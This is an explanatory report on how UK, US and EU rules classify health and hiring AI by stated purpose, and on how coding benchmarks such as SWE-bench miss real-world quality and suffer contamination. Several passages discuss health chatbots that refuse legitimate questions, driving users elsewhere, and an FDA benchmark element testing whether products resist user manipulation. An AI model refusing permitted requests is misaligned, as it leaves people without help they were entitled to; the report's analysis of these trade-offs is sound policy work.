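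Numan, a digital healthcare provider, positions its health coach, Nu, as a wellness tool and not a medical device. Numan plans to have Nu explain users' blood test results. Participants thought Nu would approach the legal boundary between the two when it began to interpret a person's medical data to manage, diagnose or treat a condition, or when Numan claimed it could.

Nu could tell every user that low iron can cause tiredness without coming near this boundary. It comes much closer if it tells one user that her iron is low and may explain her tiredness. Telling her that she is anemic sounds like a diagnosis, but participants complained that it is unclear whether the rules treat "anaemic" differently from "low iron".

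### Verbs, hedges and disclaimers

Participants listed verbs that tend to imply a medical purpose when they appear in a product's description: alleviate, analyse, assess, diagnose, estimate, evaluate, prescribe, reduce and screen. They cautioned that no single word is decisive. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is usually lifestyle advice, for example, but they thought it could be medical advice for a patient taking obesity medication. A description can also avoid every listed verb, as "Helps you understand your blood test" does, and still describe the function that might make Nu a medical device.

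The wording of the software's answers matters too. Participants thought a product that told users "You have this disease" would probably be a medical device, but one that said "You may have this disease" left the decision to the user without suggesting one. This distinction seems weak, because a frightened user may react to both sentences the same way. It also fits poorly with existing UK guidance, under which even an indicative diagnosis may count as "direct diagnosis" if the product is for the public.

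Participants felt that a disclaimer such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" shouldn't keep a product outside the device rules. They felt that whether the rules apply should depend on the product's actual functions and risks. That would be a considerable change from a system based on the manufacturer's stated intent.

### Errors at scale and the cost of safeguards

The MHRA reports participants saying that a low error rate before launch can still mean harm to many patients once a product is widely used. Suppose a note-taker makes a serious error in one consultation in 1,000, and doctors use it for a million consultations a month. That produces 1,000 serious errors a month. If doctors catch 90% of them, 100 stay in patients' records. If doctors come to trust the software and catch only half, 500 stay, even though the software is no less accurate.

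Participants feared this loss of vigilance with TORTUS and called it a "reliance bias paradox". The more accurate the notes seem, the less carefully clinicians may check them. A test that compares notes with recordings would miss this problem. It could also give a wrongly recorded allergy the same weight as a trivial error. The field has no established standard for benchmarking these products.

For tools like Nu, participants wanted technical safeguards against use beyond the stated purpose. A maker could limit answers to approved topics, switch off diagnostic answers, or direct users to a professional when they describe something high-risk. But a coach that refuses to explain a blood test may lose its users to a general-purpose chatbot that will. The coach's safety record would then look good even though the people it turned away got their advice from a less regulated source.

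Participants proposed that unregulated language models should stop giving medical advice. This would remove the reason to switch, but it would also take information away from people who can't easily see a doctor. Companies that sell regulated health tools would benefit from such a rule. The MHRA cites no figures on how many people switch.

Makers of products that don't qualify as medical devices have no duty under the UK device regulations to monitor safety after sale. Participants suggested that these companies publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why the product is not a device and how they stop its functions from expanding, though the MHRA could not enforce this.

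### The US exemption for decision support

In 2016, Congress exempted several kinds of health software from the definition of a medical device, including some software that supports clinical decisions and software that encourages a healthy lifestyle. FDA revised its guidance on both exemptions on 6 January 2026, and reissued the decision-support guidance with a minor correction on 29 January. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that FDA did not seek public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size. FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

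Decision-support software is exempt only if it meets four criteria:

- it doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as continuous glucose readings;
- it works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines;
- it makes recommendations to health professionals, not to patients or caregivers;
- it lets those professionals review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

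Software that gives one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, fails the third criterion. But FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The guidance pairs examples of such software with versions that FDA would regulate.

| FDA would not enforce the device rules | FDA would regulate it as a device |
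|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and recommends a diagnosis | Also analyses the image |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Recommends an antibiotic based on symptoms and history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |

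The same added function can therefore have opposite effects in the two countries. If a note-taking tool began suggesting diagnostic tests to doctors, it would probably move up a class in the UK. In the US, the FDA's examples of exempt software include a tool that analyses a patient's symptoms and gives a doctor a prioritised list of tests. If the tool gave that list to the patient instead, it would not qualify for this exemption.

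FDA excludes urgent decisions because a professional is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning. It also acknowledges automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. But the fourth criterion mainly requires the maker to enable checking by explaining the data, the method and the relevant facts about the patient. Users may still stop checking even if the maker does all of this, as participants feared with TORTUS.

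### Wellness claims

The lifestyle exemption covers software that is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) also describes low-risk products that FDA will leave alone even if they might legally be devices. A company may claim that its app helps people maintain a healthy weight, but not that it treats obesity. It can also say that tracking sleep and exercise, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety", but not that the app treats an anxiety disorder.

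If a wellness claim mentions a disease, FDA expects the maker to use certain wording, such as "may help to reduce the risk of". Participants in the UK workshop, however, took "reduce" as one of the verbs that signal a medical purpose.

Under the same policy, a wristband can estimate blood pressure if its maker has validated the readings and intends them only for wellness. When a reading is outside the wellness range, the product may suggest seeing a professional, but it can't name a disease or call the reading abnormal. This restriction stops a maker from offering an untested diagnosis, but it also means a person with a dangerously high reading may get a vague warning.

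FDA states that a product's being covered by the policy doesn't establish that it is safe or effective. The agency doesn't intend to check whether makers of these products comply with the rules on premarket review or on reporting injuries and malfunctions. FDA is therefore less likely to learn of problems with a wellness app than of the malfunctions and injuries that followed the changes to the TruDi surgical system.

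### One chatbot's stated purpose

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product was meant to support medical care and was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The same month, OpenAI published a survey of US adults who had used AI tools for health, and more than half said they had used them to check or explore symptoms. OpenAI reported that about seven in ten health conversations on ChatGPT took place outside normal clinic hours.

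These figures suggest that many people turn to chatbots with medical questions when no doctor is available. However, they don't describe use of ChatGPT Health, and exploring a symptom is not always a request for a diagnosis. If someone has chest pain at midnight, advice to consult a doctor doesn't settle whether to go to hospital now or wait until morning.

### FDA's ideas for generative AI

On 18 August 2026, FDA asked for comments on an approach that relies less on labels. FDA's discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not guidance or policy and leaves open whether FDA would need new legal powers.

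FDA would place each function on two axes of risk. The first is how independently the software acts. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes four positions on it:

- giving information, such as a score for the risk of a future heart problem;
- directing the user to act, such as a strong recommendation to seek emergency care;
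- taking action under a health professional's supervision;
- taking action alone.

The second axis is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without a doctor would rank lower than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke without one. Information alone can also rank high. Advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain would rank well above advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

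Specific verbs and disclaimers would matter less under this approach. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an answer can direct a user to act without containing "should" or "recommend", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. FDA would also consider how whole conversations develop, because a chatbot may begin with general information and end by telling the user what to do.

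The axes apply only to functions that are already medical devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that FDA doesn't say which generative AI functions those are. For a product like TORTUS or Nu, the main question is whether its functions are among them. Hall Render notes that some documentation tools may fall outside FDA's authority altogether.

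### Testing competence

Nobody can test every question users might ask a chatbot, so FDA is considering an evaluation like the one doctors go through, as Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reported. A maker would first run benchmark tests of safety, clinical skill and performance across different conditions. It would then confirm the results in realistic use, for example by running the software in a hospital without showing staff its answers. Riskier products might need a prospective trial. The tests would cover the finished product, because its instructions, safeguards and interface can change how the underlying model performs.

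One of the ten proposed benchmark elements tests whether the product stays within its purpose when users try to manipulate it or a long conversation drifts. Refusing too many legitimate questions would also count as a failure, according to Innolitics. This partly addresses the workshop's dilemma, since a maker couldn't pass by having its chatbot refuse everything difficult. The law firm WSGR says FDA is also asking whether to test clinicians and software as a team, and whether to compare the results with the care patients would otherwise get. Testing them together could reveal whether clinicians overlook the software's mistakes.

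Lenz (2026) argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* that FDA doesn't explain how to write design requirements for software whose answers vary and may keep changing. Makers normally derive their pass marks from these requirements. Without them, a competence test could look thorough while leaving each maker free to choose a convenient standard.

A narrow purpose makes FDA clearance easier to get. In December 2025 FDA cleared UpDoc, which uses a language model under a clinician's supervision, according to Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a fixed protocol with a conversational interface. That design may explain why MedTech Dive wrote that no medical device on the market uses generative AI "in a regulated way".

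Many device makers build on another company's model and know little about how that company trained it or when it will change. FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential "master files" covering training data, known failures, safeguards and commitments about updates. A device maker could then, with permission, refer to the file in its application. Hall Render explains that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that the device maker would still have to show that its product was safe and effective. The developers with the most to hide could choose not to submit a file.

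FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the maker monitored it more closely afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this trade, arguing that a premarket study tests only one version of a changing product. Innolitics sells services for building such monitoring, so it has a financial interest in the outcome. Lenz says FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them. The trade would expose patients to problems that a premarket study might have caught.

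### Industry, providers and patients

FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses including device makers and model developers, objected to testing for general "competency". It wants tests of specific tasks, such as gathering patient information or recognising when a case needs escalation, that show where a system is and isn't reliable. This is a good argument for narrow definitions, but FDA's proposal already allows for it in part, because benchmarks would be chosen according to each product's intended use.

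The Chamber agreed that a disclaimer doesn't make advice less directive, but asked for objective criteria and worked examples. It also warned that if a small difference in how FDA describes a product led to a much heavier burden, makers might base their designs on the category boundaries instead of the actual risk. The current rules already give them that incentive, because a company can get lighter regulation by leaving out one function or rewording one claim.

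Health care providers were more concerned with who is responsible. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups argued developers should answer for the safety and performance of these devices because developers are best equipped to evaluate them. That is convincing for faults in the model, but a hospital can more easily notice when its own doctors have stopped checking the output. The providers' argument also complicates the decision-support exemption, which assumes that professionals can judge the basis for a recommendation themselves.

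Patients also commented, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). One of the disputes that affect them most directly is whether a product is riskier when patients use it without a professional. The FDA is considering ranking such products as higher risk because patients may not recognise a wrong answer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposes any presumption that these products are riskier, arguing that a tool that collects information for a later appointment is much less risky than one that recommends an immediate change of medication.

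The Chamber's distinction is sound if patients wait for the appointment. To find out whether they do, a maker would have to study what people do after reading the answer. Covington expects that formal FDA policy on such questions could take months or years.

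## The EU exemption for narrow procedural tasks

A company can keep a health app outside medical device law by limiting what it says the app is for. The EU's AI Act gives companies a similar choice in other fields, including recruitment, education and credit. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, but a system that would otherwise count as high-risk can be exempt if it performs only "a narrow procedural task". A company that sells hiring software therefore has a legal reason to define the software's task narrowly.

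### How the Act sorts systems

An AI system can become high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an independent safety assessment under certain EU safety laws, such as those for lifts and medical devices. Or its provider, usually the company that develops it, may intend it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the justice system. The listed recruitment uses include targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example.

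A provider of a high-risk system must assess and reduce its risks, check the quality of the data, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible. It must also have a quality management system, monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents. The system has to pass a conformity assessment before sale, but providers of recruitment software can carry this out themselves. Some organisations that use high-risk systems must also assess the effects on fundamental rights. The Commission is taking comments on a template for that assessment until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

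The law firm Gowling WLG tells businesses that a system's classification determines their compliance burden, the cost of deployment and, in some cases, whether they can use the system at all.

### The four conditions

Article 6(3) exempts a system listed in Annex III if it meets any one of four conditions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of each.

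| The system only has to | Example that could qualify | What would go too far |
|---|---|---|
| Perform a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Judging whether applicants are suitable |
| Improve the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Offering a substantially different solution |
| Detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
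| Prepare for a later assessment | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a decision on the case |

Each condition exempts systems on the grounds that they don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The Commission says providers should interpret the conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. But it also says a system that meets one of them needs no separate assessment of whether it poses a significant risk. The exemption doesn't cover systems that are high-risk because of product safety law.

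A provider can claim the exemption without an authority's prior approval. Before sale, it writes its own assessment, which states the system's intended purpose, why the system would normally be high-risk, which exemption condition it meets and why it doesn't profile people. Authorities can ask to see the assessment.

A system that profiles people doesn't qualify for the exemption, even if it meets one of the conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Recording job applicants' ages isn't necessarily profiling, but using their data to predict their performance is.

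### Three tools for handling CVs

Suppose 400 people apply for a job and the recruiter has time to read 80 CVs. A tool that copies each applicant's education, jobs and skills into a standard layout still leaves the recruiter with 400 CVs and no suggestion about which to read. In a draft, the European Commission says that converting file formats, or sorting degrees into standard categories without giving them any evaluative weight, may count as a preparatory task. It also considers a tool exempt if it organises CVs into a database that recruiters can search. The draft calls organising CVs this way a narrow procedural task but cites the condition for preparatory tasks. The mismatch makes little practical difference, since work that comes before an assessment can meet both conditions.

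A more ambitious tool labels each CV "more useful" or "less useful". The Commission doesn't discuss this exact product, but it says that sorting material into "useful" and "less useful" for a human assessment involves a value judgement and so isn't a narrow procedural task. If the tool labels 80 CVs "more useful", the recruiter will probably read those and ignore the other 320. The tool would very likely also be profiling applicants, because it uses personal data to evaluate them.

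A tool that ranks the applicants from 1 to 400 is high-risk for the same reasons. The Commission gives the example of a system that produces scores or a list of the "top 5 candidates". Recruiters can override the output, but it is still a primary input to their decision.

The exemption therefore no longer applies once the software affects which applicants are considered, however easy or difficult the task is technically. Ranking applicants by years of experience could be done with a simple formula, while copying 400 differently designed CVs into one layout might take a much more capable model.

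A tool can lose the exemption by adding one function. If the formatting tool also flagged unexplained employment gaps as potential problems, it would resemble a background-check system that the Commission classes as high-risk. Software that writes a job description is exempt if a recruiter supplies the tasks and required qualifications, but not if the software chooses the qualifications itself.

Whether a tool is high-risk also depends on who uses it. Software that ranks vacancies and shows the results only to the jobseeker isn't on the list of high-risk uses, but similar software is high-risk if an employment agency uses it to decide which vacancies its jobseekers see.

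The distinction is least convincing for search. The searchable CV database is exempt, but the Commission treats a tool as high-risk if it searches CV databases and websites and produces a shortlist of people who match a recruiter's criteria. A recruiter could type "five years' experience, fluent German" into either one and get a list of names. It would help if the final guidelines explained how much matching a database can do before its search results count as a shortlist.

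### How an exempt tool could still exclude people

Formatting CVs can affect who gets the job, even if the tool doesn't score or rank anyone. Suppose the tool reads 95% of the degrees on the 400 CVs correctly. Of its 20 mistakes, 16 are among the 40 applicants with foreign degrees and four are among the other 360. If the recruiter searches the database for people with a bachelor's degree, 40% of the foreign-educated applicants may not appear, compared with about 1% of the rest.

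A provider could argue that this is a malfunction and that the tool's purpose remains purely procedural. An authority might reply that the tool materially influences the outcome because it determines which CVs a search can find. If the exemption holds, the Act's high-risk rules do not require the provider to test for such errors. Data protection and discrimination law still apply, but a rejected applicant would probably never learn that the software had misread a degree.

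### Disclaimers, human review and split systems

The draft guidelines block several easy ways of making a product look less risky than it is, including disclaimers that the company's own marketing contradicts. If an AI assistant's terms of service rule out recruitment but the company's website shows a manager using it to pick the best of 50 CVs, the European Commission would count recruitment as part of the intended purpose. It would do the same if a company presented a general-purpose assistant as suitable for almost anything and didn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Participants in the MHRA's workshop on health products were also sceptical of disclaimers.

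A provider that clearly states the exclusion in all its materials may still avoid high-risk status, even if it can guess that some recruiters will ignore the exclusion. The Act's term for this is "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems must account for such misuse when they assess risks. But the misuse doesn't in itself make a system high-risk, because it falls outside the intended purpose. A provider whose system isn't high-risk therefore has no such duty under these rules, although it may be best placed to foresee the misuse.

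An employer that uses the assistant to rank CVs anyway may take on the provider's duties under the rule on changing a system's purpose. A small business that pastes CVs into a chatbot is unlikely to know this.

The EU has been less willing to rely on stated purpose elsewhere. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, bans systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers systems that providers intend for this use. It also covers systems intended for other uses if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the systems lack adequate safeguards.

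Adding a human reviewer doesn't change a system's classification either. The Commission reasons that a reviewer doesn't alter the system's purpose, and that the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In its background-check example, a caseworker formally reviews each applicant, but the employer may exclude people whom the software marks "high risk" before the caseworker opens their files. Human involvement can help a provider only as evidence that the system's task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. Human review counts for more under the US exemption for decision-support software.

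Splitting a product into modules doesn't exempt them if they jointly influence a decision. If a company sold one module that formats CVs, another that extracts skills and a third that scores applicants, and claimed that the first two were exempt, the Commission would assess all three as a single high-risk system. The same formatting module could be exempt if the company sold it separately and it didn't feed a scoring tool. The outcome is less clear when an employer connects one company's formatting tool to another company's ranking tool, since neither company designed the combination.

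The guidelines won't be binding even in their final form, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They appeared late, on 19 May 2026. The original deadline was 2 February, and separate guidance on how to comply is still to come, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, expects a final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026, but the Commission doesn't appear to have published one by early December.

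### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Digital Omnibus, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for the uses listed in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Companies that follow the official standards can presume that they comply with the corresponding rules, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by then.

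The delay could have a lasting effect, because systems already on the market before the new date will have to meet the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after it. A company that launches a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 could keep selling it without meeting those rules, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

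In November 2025, the Commission also proposed abolishing the duty to register exempt systems. Providers would only have had to document their assessment and show it to authorities on request. The final regulation kept the duty. Under Article 49(2), a provider that concludes that a system listed in Annex III isn't high-risk must still register itself and the system in an EU database before selling it or putting it into service. The European Union called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

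However, the amended registration form no longer requires providers to summarise why they consider the system exempt or list the countries where it is available. They still have to describe the system's purpose and name the condition they rely on. An employer or journalist who looks up a CV tool could learn that its maker considers it a narrow procedural task, but not why. The provider keeps its reasons in its own file, which authorities can request.

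The amendments also narrowed the rules for AI in regulated products. A system is no longer a safety component if it is used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that predicts which floors of an office building will be busy and sends lifts there in advance isn't a safety component, because people would only wait longer if it failed. If the software also controls how the doors close, it is a safety component, even if its maker describes it as a convenience feature, because a failure could injure someone.

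This exception is a useful check on the maker's description because it depends on what would happen if the software failed. Article 6(3) has no equivalent, so a provider of CV software has to show that the task is procedural or preparatory, but doesn't have to separately assess what would happen to applicants if the software did it badly.

### A lighter burden and a reason to understate

The exemption is sensible for many products. The Commission's examples include software that schedules interviews and software that emails applicants to acknowledge their applications. If these had to meet every high-risk requirement, small companies would spend a lot of money for very little protection, and authorities would have less time for systems that decide people's prospects. The EU acknowledged in the amendments that complying with the Act had proved more burdensome than expected.

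The exemption also gives companies a good reason to leave evaluation out of their products. A company that sells a CV-formatting tool might decide that adding a suitability score isn't worth the extra compliance work. If recruiters then read the CVs themselves, the rule has kept a risky function out of hiring. But if they paste the CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and ask it for the best five, the risk moves to a system that nobody tested for recruitment.

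The main weakness is that the company with the most to gain from an exemption also decides whether it applies. A company could describe a tool that hides weak applications as one that "organises" them, and recruiters could start using the tool before any official read that description. Authorities can investigate afterwards, order the company to comply and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules, but they first have to suspect a problem. The deleted summary of reasons would have helped them decide which registered systems to examine.

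A company can avoid even this limited scrutiny by claiming that its product isn't on the Annex III list. It then has no duty to document an assessment under Article 6(4) or to register the product. Some products do fall outside the list, such as software that checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording. But when a product is borderline, the lack of these records makes the company's claim harder to check than a claim to the exemption.

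There is little evidence yet of how often companies use or misuse the exemption, because Article 6(3) doesn't apply until December 2027. After that, the database should show the number of systems that providers have registered as exempt and the conditions they rely on. To find out how many of those claims are justified, authorities would have to sample the registered systems, request the providers' assessments and compare them with what the software does for its customers. They would also have to look for unregistered hiring tools on the market.

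## Coding benchmarks and the work they leave out

A company that sells hiring software may define its task narrowly to avoid legal duties. Researchers who build benchmarks define theirs narrowly so that a computer can mark the answers. When every group uses the same problems and scoring rule, anyone can compare the results, and each group can quickly tell whether a change to its system helped.

Computer hardware went through a similar change earlier. As Roig (2025) recounts in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, companies typically reported processor performance from small artificial tests, some of them their own, that little resembled real workloads. The SPEC CPU suite gave buyers a neutral way to compare processors by introducing shared, repeatable tasks based on realistic software, such as compiling programs and compressing files.

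AI developers can also use automatic scores to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, suggested in *Research Update* (2025) that this training may make models better at tasks a program can check than at tasks that need human judgment.

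A shared test becomes misleading when people treat its score as a measure of general ability. Roig quotes Raji and colleagues, who in 2021 called it "ultimately dangerous and deceptive" to present a benchmark as general purpose. They argued that doing so misdirects task design, hides the biases and subjective judgments in the data, and may lead people to misuse models. The word problems in GSM8K, for instance, can test grade-school mathematics well but general reasoning poorly.

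### How a software issue becomes a test problem

The coding benchmark SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a good case for this objection because its problems come from real work. Open-source projects keep their code in a public repository, where users report bugs and request features as "issues". To resolve an issue, a developer writes a change to the code, called a patch, and submits it as a pull request. The project's maintainers review the patch and decide whether to merge it into the main code.

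OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how an issue becomes a scored problem:

1. The benchmark's builders take a resolved issue from one of 12 Python repositories, along with the pull request that resolved it.
2. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix.
3. The model writes a patch without seeing the tests.
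4. A program runs some tests that fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and others that check whether existing features still work.
5. The model passes only if its patch passes every test.

Someone reported that Django, a framework for building websites, allowed usernames to end with an invisible line break. The fix changes only a few characters. One test can check that Django rejects such a username, and others can check that ordinary usernames still work.

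Some of the original SWE-bench problems were unfair because the issue was vague or only one particular solution could pass the tests. In 2024, OpenAI worked with software engineers to review 1,699 problems, with three engineers checking each, and kept 500. Scores on this set, called SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models.

### What a passing patch can lack

Maintainers check whether a patch works, but they also want other developers to be able to read, test and change it, because they have to maintain it for years. In its 2025 study, METR examined how much of this is missed by automatic tests. It gave 18 real issues from two large open-source projects to an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The issues weren't from SWE-bench, but METR scored the patches as SWE-bench does, with hidden tests from the original pull requests.

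The agent passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then read 15 of its patches, four of which had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. The four passing patches had these problems:

- all four lacked adequate tests of their own for major parts of the new code;
- three had missing or substandard documentation;
- three broke the project's rules on formatting or data types;
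- two had other quality problems, such as verbose, brittle or unreadable code;
- one didn't implement the main function correctly, even though it passed every test.

METR estimated that a person would need another 26 minutes, on average, to get a passing patch ready. The original maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to resolve the issues from scratch, so the agent could still have saved time. But the patch would have counted as finished on the benchmark with about a third of the work remaining.

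Four passing patches are too few to estimate how common each problem is. METR's researchers reviewed the patches without the original developers. Both projects also have unusually strict standards, and a small team writing a script for its own use might not care about the missing documentation. The agent was fairly basic, and METR thought that better instructions might fix some of the problems.

### Whether maintainers would merge the patches

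In a larger study, METR (2026) had four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. They came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

Maintainers sometimes disagree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without telling them whether a human or a model wrote each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, and METR used that figure as the standard for the models. Suppose a model passes the tests on 60% of issues and maintainers would merge its patches for 30%. METR divides 30% by 0.68 to get 44%, so the gap between the test pass rate and the merge rate is 16 points instead of 30.

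Even with this adjustment, the models scored about 24 points lower on average with maintainers than on the automatic tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the original problem.

The review was not entirely realistic. The maintainers worked on old versions of the code without their usual automatic checks, and may have recognised some of the human patches. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. But each model had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after getting comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. A patch that needs one round of corrections may still be useful. But a company that reads a 60% score as "resolves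 60% of our issues" will underestimate how much reviewing its staff must do.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting the score

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, partly because the tests also rejected correct patches. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or problems with the benchmark. It audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the problems had serious faults in the tests or the description.

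In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests tried to load a function, `get_annotation`, whose name wasn't in the issue, so a correct patch that used another name could fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. For example, one original pull request had fixed three issues, and the benchmark described only one of them but tested all three.

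The faulty problems are about 82 of the full 500, or 16%. If a model without inside knowledge could pass none of them, its score could not exceed about 84%, and the best models were already close to that. METR had found a valid patch rejected for only one of the 27 issues it checked, but OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests were more likely.

The issues and their solutions are public, and developers train models on public code, so models can memorize the solutions. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three could reproduce details of some problems or their original fixes. Gemini did so for the Django username issue when given only its identification number. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, the tests required a setting that was missing from the issue, and in its written reasoning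 GPT-5.2 recalled the Django release that introduced the setting.

The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to retire the benchmark, since contamination can make rivals look better. That is possible, but OpenAI also showed that its own model was contaminated, and anyone can inspect the faulty tests it described.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later retracted the recommendation. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If only 70% were sound, a score of 80.3% must include passes on some broken ones. Some faults make a task easier. Human reviewers found that the main fault in 9.4% of tasks was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

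### AI coding and research in late 2026

Newer models have since overtaken the ones these studies used. METR now measures progress mainly by a model's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time on tasks that take skilled people about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the longest horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

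Models were weaker on tasks where success depended on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

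In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks from the company's own researchers that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

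These figures describe useful work better than a benchmark does, but they depend on which tasks researchers give agents. The success rate will understate progress if researchers assign harder tasks as the agents improve, and it will overstate how much of the job agents can do if researchers keep the hardest tasks for themselves. In a September post, OpenAI cautioned that research has many possible bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't keep up with its measures of agents' work.

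### Weak evidence across 445 benchmarks

SWE-bench is better than most benchmarks in that it uses real issues from real projects. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. The table gives some of their other results.

| What the benchmark's creators did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
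| Gave evidence that the test measured it | 53.4% |
| Compared results with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness", which people understand differently. Only about 41% of all the benchmarks therefore had a widely agreed definition. The 53.4% figure is also generous because it includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design better captured what users wanted.

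Convenient data can limit a test in ways its creators may not notice. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam's writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score may not predict how it handles larger numbers. More than a quarter of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed relied at least partly on data that was easy to get.

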